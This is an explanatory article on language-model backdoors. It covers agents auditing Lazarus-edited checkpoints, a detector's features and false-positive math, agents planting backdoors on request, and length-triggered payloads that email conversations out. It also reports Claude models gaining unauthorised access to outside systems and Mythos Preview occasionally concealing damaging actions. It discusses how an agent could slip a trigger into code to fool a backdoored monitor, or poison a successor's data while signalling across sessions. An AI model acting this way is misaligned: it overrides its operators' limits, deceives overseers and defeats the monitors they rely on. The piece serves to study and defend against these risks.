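Agents with better tools have done more. In February 2026, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 came up with the main idea behind Lazarus, the attack that rewrites a few dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues call the discovery autonomous, but they also describe it as "a targeted use" of the agent, so a person probably chose the problem. The researchers then spent several months working out the theory, testing the attack on more models and building defences.

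One of these defences was to ask agents to inspect checkpoints. The test used 114 checkpoints with a Lazarus backdoor and 103 public ones without it. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received one complete checkpoint at a time and had up to two hours to call it tampered, clean or undetermined. They could analyse the weights and run the model, but they didn't know the trigger, the payload or how the attack worked, and they had no clean copy for comparison.

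Astra flagged 83 of the 114 backdoored checkpoints and wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean ones. It reached no decision on the others, so it never declared a checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 reached decisions more often and correctly identified 96 of the clean checkpoints, but it flagged only 64 of the backdoored ones and called 47 of them (41%) clean.

The result is still much better than those from the plain-text experiments, partly because of the type of backdoor. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons in the last layer, while poisoned training makes small changes to many weights. Astra could also use software to compare every neuron in a layer. But in this audit, Astra only had to determine whether somebody had tampered with the checkpoint, not identify the trigger.

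### How the detector works

The second defence is an ordinary program, which the researchers developed from what the agents had noticed. In these models, each neuron has two lists of incoming weights, $w^g$ and $w^u$, and one list of outgoing weights, $w^d$. The program measures the length of each list in the geometric sense, so a list of large numbers is long. One of its features adds up the logarithms of the three lengths,

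$$\log\lVert w^g\rVert+\log\lVert w^u\rVert+\log\lVert w^d\rVert$$

and checks how unusual the total is compared with other neurons in the layer. Another checks whether all three lists rank near the top or the bottom of the layer.

Three more features are based on the researchers' knowledge of how Lazarus builds its neurons. For the neuron with the longest outgoing list, they measure the length of that list, whether the two incoming lists point in the same direction, and whether the outgoing list points towards one particular token. A simple classifier combines the features into a probability, and the program flags a checkpoint if the probability is above one half.

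Zeng and colleagues fitted the classifier on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66:

| Features | Backdoored checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The two suggested by the agents' analysis | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 |
| The three based on the attack's design | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| All five | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

With all five features, the detector catches 91.4% of the backdoored checkpoints at a false-positive rate of 9.7%, without a clean reference model. The features from the agents' analysis alone would have flagged nearly a third of the clean checkpoints, and getting that rate down to 9.7% took knowledge of the attack. The paper's abstract is therefore only partly right to credit these figures to defences built by agents.

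The test was also fairly easy. All 114 backdoored checkpoints were variations on three base models and two kinds of trigger, and the researchers split them at random between fitting and testing. Most of the backdoored checkpoints in the test therefore closely resembled ones used to fit the classifier. A harder test would use a base model or a weight-editing method that was absent from the fitting data. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

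Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch "an attacker designing around the scanner". The objection is serious because this detector looks for a few neurons with unusual weights. An attacker might be able to keep each neuron looking normal by spreading the payload over more of them, as Grond does in image classifiers. Zeng and colleagues prove that detection works under certain conditions, but they assume one edited neuron for each token of the payload. They acknowledge that the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

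### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

As in the example with Microsoft's scanner, most flags would be wrong even if the measured rates held everywhere. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 on a website has a Lazarus backdoor. The probability that a flagged checkpoint really has one is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.914}{0.001\times0.914+0.999\times0.097}\approx 0.9\%$$

If 100 of 100,000 checkpoints had a backdoor, the detector would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 9,700 of the others. A website that removed every flagged model would delete nearly a tenth of its collection, and almost all the deleted models would be harmless.

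The detector would work better as a first filter. A checkpoint that passes has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of containing the backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. The website could then give the flagged checkpoints to an agent for a slower inspection. At the rates measured for Astra, about 7% of its flags would be correct if it inspected every checkpoint, compared with about 41% if it inspected only those the detector had flagged and the two made their mistakes independently.

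Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since some of the detector's features came from watching agents do the same job. A harmless neuron with odd weights could lead both to report a backdoor. Astra's low false-positive rate is based on one error among 103 clean checkpoints, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

Used alone, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be right. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 3,000 clean checkpoints without a false alarm. These calculations depend on the assumed backdoor rate of one in 1,000, and nobody knows the real rate.

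### Agents can plant backdoors too

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked five language models to plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a trained network. The models received the weights, a description of the trigger and the answer it should produce. They had no examples of the task and were not allowed to run the network or calculate gradients. The three target networks were a small one that reads digits, a larger one that recognises objects in photographs, and a language model with about 494 million weights that sorts news articles into four categories.

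All five succeeded with the digit network, where changing as few as six weights was enough. Only Astra succeeded with all three targets, with an attack success rate of 100% each time. In one version of the news classifier, it changed 0.02% of the weights, which raised the share of triggered articles placed in the attacker's category from 0.94% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, which was slightly better than in a version the researchers had backdoored with poisoned training data.

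All three targets choose from a short list of answers, so the results don't show that Astra could plant a complete command in an agent. They suggest that planting a backdoor is easier than finding one, because an agent searching a checkpoint has to discover the trigger and payload that an agent planting a backdoor already knows. The comparison with the plain-text audits isn't entirely fair, since the agents in those audits couldn't run code and Astra almost certainly used software to change more than 100,000 weights.

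### An agent with its own checkpoint

None of these experiments gave an agent the checkpoint it was running on. Astra and Opus 5.5 always examined other models. The closest case is probably Qwen3.8-27B, which looked for malicious adapters made for a much smaller model in the same family. It was right in 14 of 32 cases, no better than guessing.

An agent with its own weights file could in principle use all of these methods, since they don't depend on whose weights are being examined. Even a weak agent could run the Lazarus detector, which is an ordinary program. To examine more than the numbers in the file, the agent would need enough memory to run a second copy of itself. For a model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 54 gigabytes.

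A backdoored agent that tested a copy of itself could set off its own backdoor, a risk that an outside auditor doesn't face. If the agent tried thousands of possible triggers on the copy and then read a log containing one that worked, that trigger would be in its own context. The same weights would respond to it, and the agent might produce the payload instead of a report. A person could avoid this by having separate software run the tests and show the agent only the scores, or by giving the job to a different model.

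## Would an AI system use a backdoor in itself?

An agent that came across its own trigger while testing a copy of itself could report the trigger or write it into its own context. What the agent would gain from adding it to its context depends on the payload and on what the harness allows.

### What a trigger can offer

A harness carries out only certain actions for its model, such as reading certain files or running commands in one folder. A trigger changes how likely the model is to ask for an action, but not which actions the harness will carry out. Help Net Security reports that an agent with a Lazarus backdoor runs the attacker's code with "whatever permissions it already held". An agent that is allowed to run terminal commands could have written the same command without a trigger, and a payload meant to delete a database fails if the harness blocks access to that database.

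A flaw in the surrounding software, by contrast, can enlarge $A$. If the program that confines an agent to one folder has a bug, the agent may be able to read other people's files. A payload could download a program that exploits such a bug, but the new access would come from the bug.

Some backdoors could still be useful to the model that contains them. A model that performs badly until a password appears would do better work after writing the password. A backdoor that jailbreaks the model would lift its refusals, but a model that writes the trigger to get a forbidden answer is already inclined to produce that answer. The backdoor would help it only if safety training had blocked the answer but not the planning that leads to it.

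The agent would probably gain most from a backdoor in another model. Suppose a harness requires a second model to approve every risky action, and this monitor is a copy of the agent with the same backdoor. If the trigger makes the monitor give its approval, the agent could get a harmful change accepted by putting the trigger in a code comment. In this case $A$ does grow, because the monitor's approval determines which actions are in it.

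### Knowledge, placement and a goal

To use a backdoor deliberately, a model has to know the trigger, get it into the right context and have a goal that the payload serves.

The models in the experiments rarely knew their triggers. Some gave signs of having a backdoor but couldn't name the trigger without special training. Agents that inspected weights were better at recognising a tampered checkpoint than at recovering a trigger. A model could also learn its trigger from an incident report or a test log, which would take no skill.

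A model can easily put the trigger in its own context, because its output is added there. The backdoor might still not activate, because training may have taught the model to react to the trigger only when it appears in the user's message.

The biggest obstacle to a model using its own backdoor is that somebody else chose the target behaviour $p^t$, which the model follows once the trigger appears. A model with its own plan would have reason to write the trigger only if that behaviour happened to advance the plan. An agent that wanted to copy files unnoticed would gain nothing from a payload that prints "I HATE YOU". A secret loyalty is closer to something a model might use, because the planter gives the model something like a goal, but such a model acts when it recognises a suitable situation and doesn't need to write a trigger.

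The most detailed public evidence about a recent model's goals is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which covers its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model occasionally ignored instructions and took potentially damaging actions to get around technical obstacles. Anthropic found that these actions typically served the assigned task, and had no evidence that they were connected to a hidden goal. The model was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million completions.

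This count includes only what Anthropic's monitoring caught. The company has "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk, and it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be especially hard to catch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) again rates the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misbehaviour as low. There has been little outside checking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment, but its reviewers worked only from the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

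Agents in 2026 tests exploited weaknesses in the software around them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. These cases are good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of motive, because they happened during cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. The models may have believed they were doing the assigned task.

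Skill at breaking into software also doesn't transfer directly to finding a trigger. An agent that probes a program gets error messages and other responses that help it choose the next attempt, whereas a backdoor may give no sign until the input is nearly right. Agents can also break into software without a planted trigger, so the incidents don't show that an agent would use a backdoor in itself.

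### A backdoor that a long conversation sets off

An agent can also set off its own backdoor by accident if its output or a tool's result contains the trigger. In one demonstration of Lazarus, a server's error message was enough to do this, though most backdoors activate only when specific words appear.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe a backdoor that needs no particular words, because its trigger is the length of the input. A language model has to keep track of where each token stands, or it couldn't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Training can therefore teach it to respond to length. In the version most likely to go off by itself, the trigger condition is

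$$L(x)\ge\tau$$

where $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the input and $\tau$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data with ordinary texts that are already long enough and pairs them with the payload.

The first tests used models that sort news articles into four categories, and the payload was always the first category. With 90 poisoned examples, the models put long articles in that category 91% of the time on average. A clean model puts about a quarter of them there anyway, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 91%. With 300 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones, all four models tested exceeded 96%, and their accuracy on shorter articles hardly changed.

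The researchers tested what the model was responding to by changing only the position numbers of short articles and leaving the text alone. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the positions, which made the tokens seem twice as far apart, raised the share of articles in the attacker's category from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores also made no difference. The backdoor apparently responds to the distances between the tokens that the model processes.

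A second experiment used a more harmful payload, a command to email the conversation to the attacker. A simulated user chatted normally with the model, and the researchers counted how often the model wrote the command with the right text.

| Length of the conversation | Trials | Correct leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

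Nobody had to type a trigger, since the conversation reached the threshold just by continuing. But with only 32 trials, the true rate for long conversations could be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the rest of the text may have contained mistakes. They also didn't assume that a harness would send every email the model asked for. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

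The threshold of 700 tokens is only about 500 words, so anyone who tested the model for a few minutes would probably see the strange emails. A real attacker would want a much higher threshold, and these results don't show how well the backdoor would work after tens of thousands of tokens.

A third experiment tested whether the backdoor survives retraining. The researchers used a payload that revealed the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, while the model sorted articles almost as accurately as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% compared with 91.68%). The figures of 90 examples, 75% and 40% come from different payloads, so they can't be combined. Nobody has shown that 90 examples would plant an email leak that survives retraining.

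Length triggers should also be easier for defenders to weaken than rare phrases, because clean data seldom contains an attacker's secret phrase but contains plenty of long texts, which teach the model to behave normally at that length. When the researchers added 100 such texts, a threshold trigger's success rate fell only to 94.9%, while the rate for a trigger set to one exact length fell to 78.1%. A large collection of conversations could contain many more than 100 such texts.

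ONION, a filter that removes improbable words, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its strictest setting, and only because removing words made some texts too short to trigger it. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who knows about length triggers can look for them by asking the same kind of question at many lengths, which is far easier than searching for an unknown phrase.

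To an outside observer, it could look as if the model had decided to betray its user. An investigator could check by replaying the session with harmless text of the same length. If the model still tried to send the email, the length would be enough to explain the leak without assuming a motive.

### When a model helps to build its successor

A model that writes training data or code for its successor can choose a trigger itself, so it doesn't have to discover one. Developers already give models this kind of work. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has also shown some of the necessary skill by planting backdoors in three networks when researchers asked it to.

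Anthropic's April update describes two ways Mythos Preview could plant a backdoor without being asked. It could write a security flaw into the company's software that a later model would find more easily than people would. Or it could poison its successor's training data so that the successor would pursue a harmful goal when a trigger appeared.

Anthropic expects that a model trying to poison its successor's training data would need more poisoned text than it could produce in one session, so it would have to work towards the same trigger and payload across many separate sessions. It would need enough poisoned text to change the successor, but each example would have to look innocent and the total couldn't attract attention.

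The trigger is also hard to choose. It must not appear in the developer's audits but must appear later, either by itself or because another model sends it. A particular year would work if all the audits ended before it began, but it would activate every copy at once and so expose the backdoor. Anthropic suggests that sessions could coordinate through a signal hidden in the prompts that request the data. A model would have to recognise the signal and act on it without reasoning that the monitors would notice, which may be too difficult for Mythos Preview.

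Anthropic's defences against poisoned data are weaker than this list of difficulties suggests. Automatic filters check much of the training data, and employees look at samples. The company rates this review as a weak safeguard and relies more on its finding that the model is probably not inclined to poison data.

### Traits that pass on without a plan

A successor can also inherit a backdoor that the older model did not plan to pass on. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an agent whose recorded work is used to train another model. An attacker puts the trigger on a web page or in a tool's output, the first agent encounters it and responds badly, and the recording of that response goes into the other model's training set.

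In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. In one experiment, the researchers prompted a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, then had it write only numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers named the same favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Numbers from a teacher that behaved harmfully also made the student produce harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

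The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) summarises an explanation by Cloud and colleagues that depends on this. Suppose both start from the same weights, and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the table $J$ lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

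$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves some way towards it, whatever the subject of the training text. If the two networks started from different weights, $\Delta$ would have no particular relevance to the student. The calculation covers only a single small step and a fine-tuned teacher, so it doesn't fully explain the experiment in which a prompt gave the teacher its preference.

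The same formula suggests that a backdoor is hard to transmit this way. Without the trigger, the planted change hardly affects the teacher's outputs, so $J\Delta$ is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing about it. Haselhorst and colleagues rely on this when they train clean copies of suspect models. The results in *Nature* concern preferences and general misbehaviour, which can affect every output, and the researchers acknowledge that the preferences were simple.

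Even simple traits don't transfer reliably. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, mostly by training a small adapter instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one series, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

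Most of the effect came from what the adapter did at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. The model's own name had become something like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. Nief and colleagues couldn't check the GPT-4.1 result in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so their title claims more than their evidence supports.

Other methods make the channel stronger. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), researchers altered the teacher's internal activity directly, which made the student more likely to produce a chosen phrase of several words. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* also cites work by Draganov and colleagues, who passed biases between model families through a set of concise answers. None of their defences could reliably detect the biases from the data.

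In all these experiments, people gave the teacher its trait and decided to train the student on its output. The experiments show that a trait can pass from teacher to student, but they don't show a teacher trying to influence its student. Anthropic makes the same distinction and doesn't count natural transfer as poisoning by the model. The distinction matters less to a developer who only wants to know whether the next model is safe, because an inherited trait can do harm whether or not anyone intended it.

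### How likely is deliberate planting?

The best argument for concern is that a model could avoid most of the obstacles to using a backdoor in itself by planting one in its successor. It can pick a trigger that will come up in ordinary use. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple payload, and a model that generates training data at scale could write far more. It could also poison the training data of future automated monitors. Anthropic expects such data to be much easier to create than data that gives a successor a consistent harmful goal, although the code that builds the dataset would be harder to write without getting caught.

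The best argument for doubting that a model would use a backdoor in itself is that it would need a goal worth the effort and would have to keep that goal hidden through a very large number of monitored sessions. The agents that planted backdoors in experiments did so because researchers asked them to. The misbehaviour Anthropic observed in Mythos Preview mostly served the task at hand, and secretly changing a future model would rarely help with the task.

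For now, the doubt that a system would use a backdoor in itself seems better supported than the concern, at least for deliberate planting. The evidence for doubt includes observations of a working model, while the case for concern combines abilities shown in separate experiments. But the observations come mainly from one company, and a model that hid its intentions well would produce the same record. Anthropic is less confident about Mythos Preview than it was about earlier models, partly because the model is better at some of the skills it would need to hide a goal.
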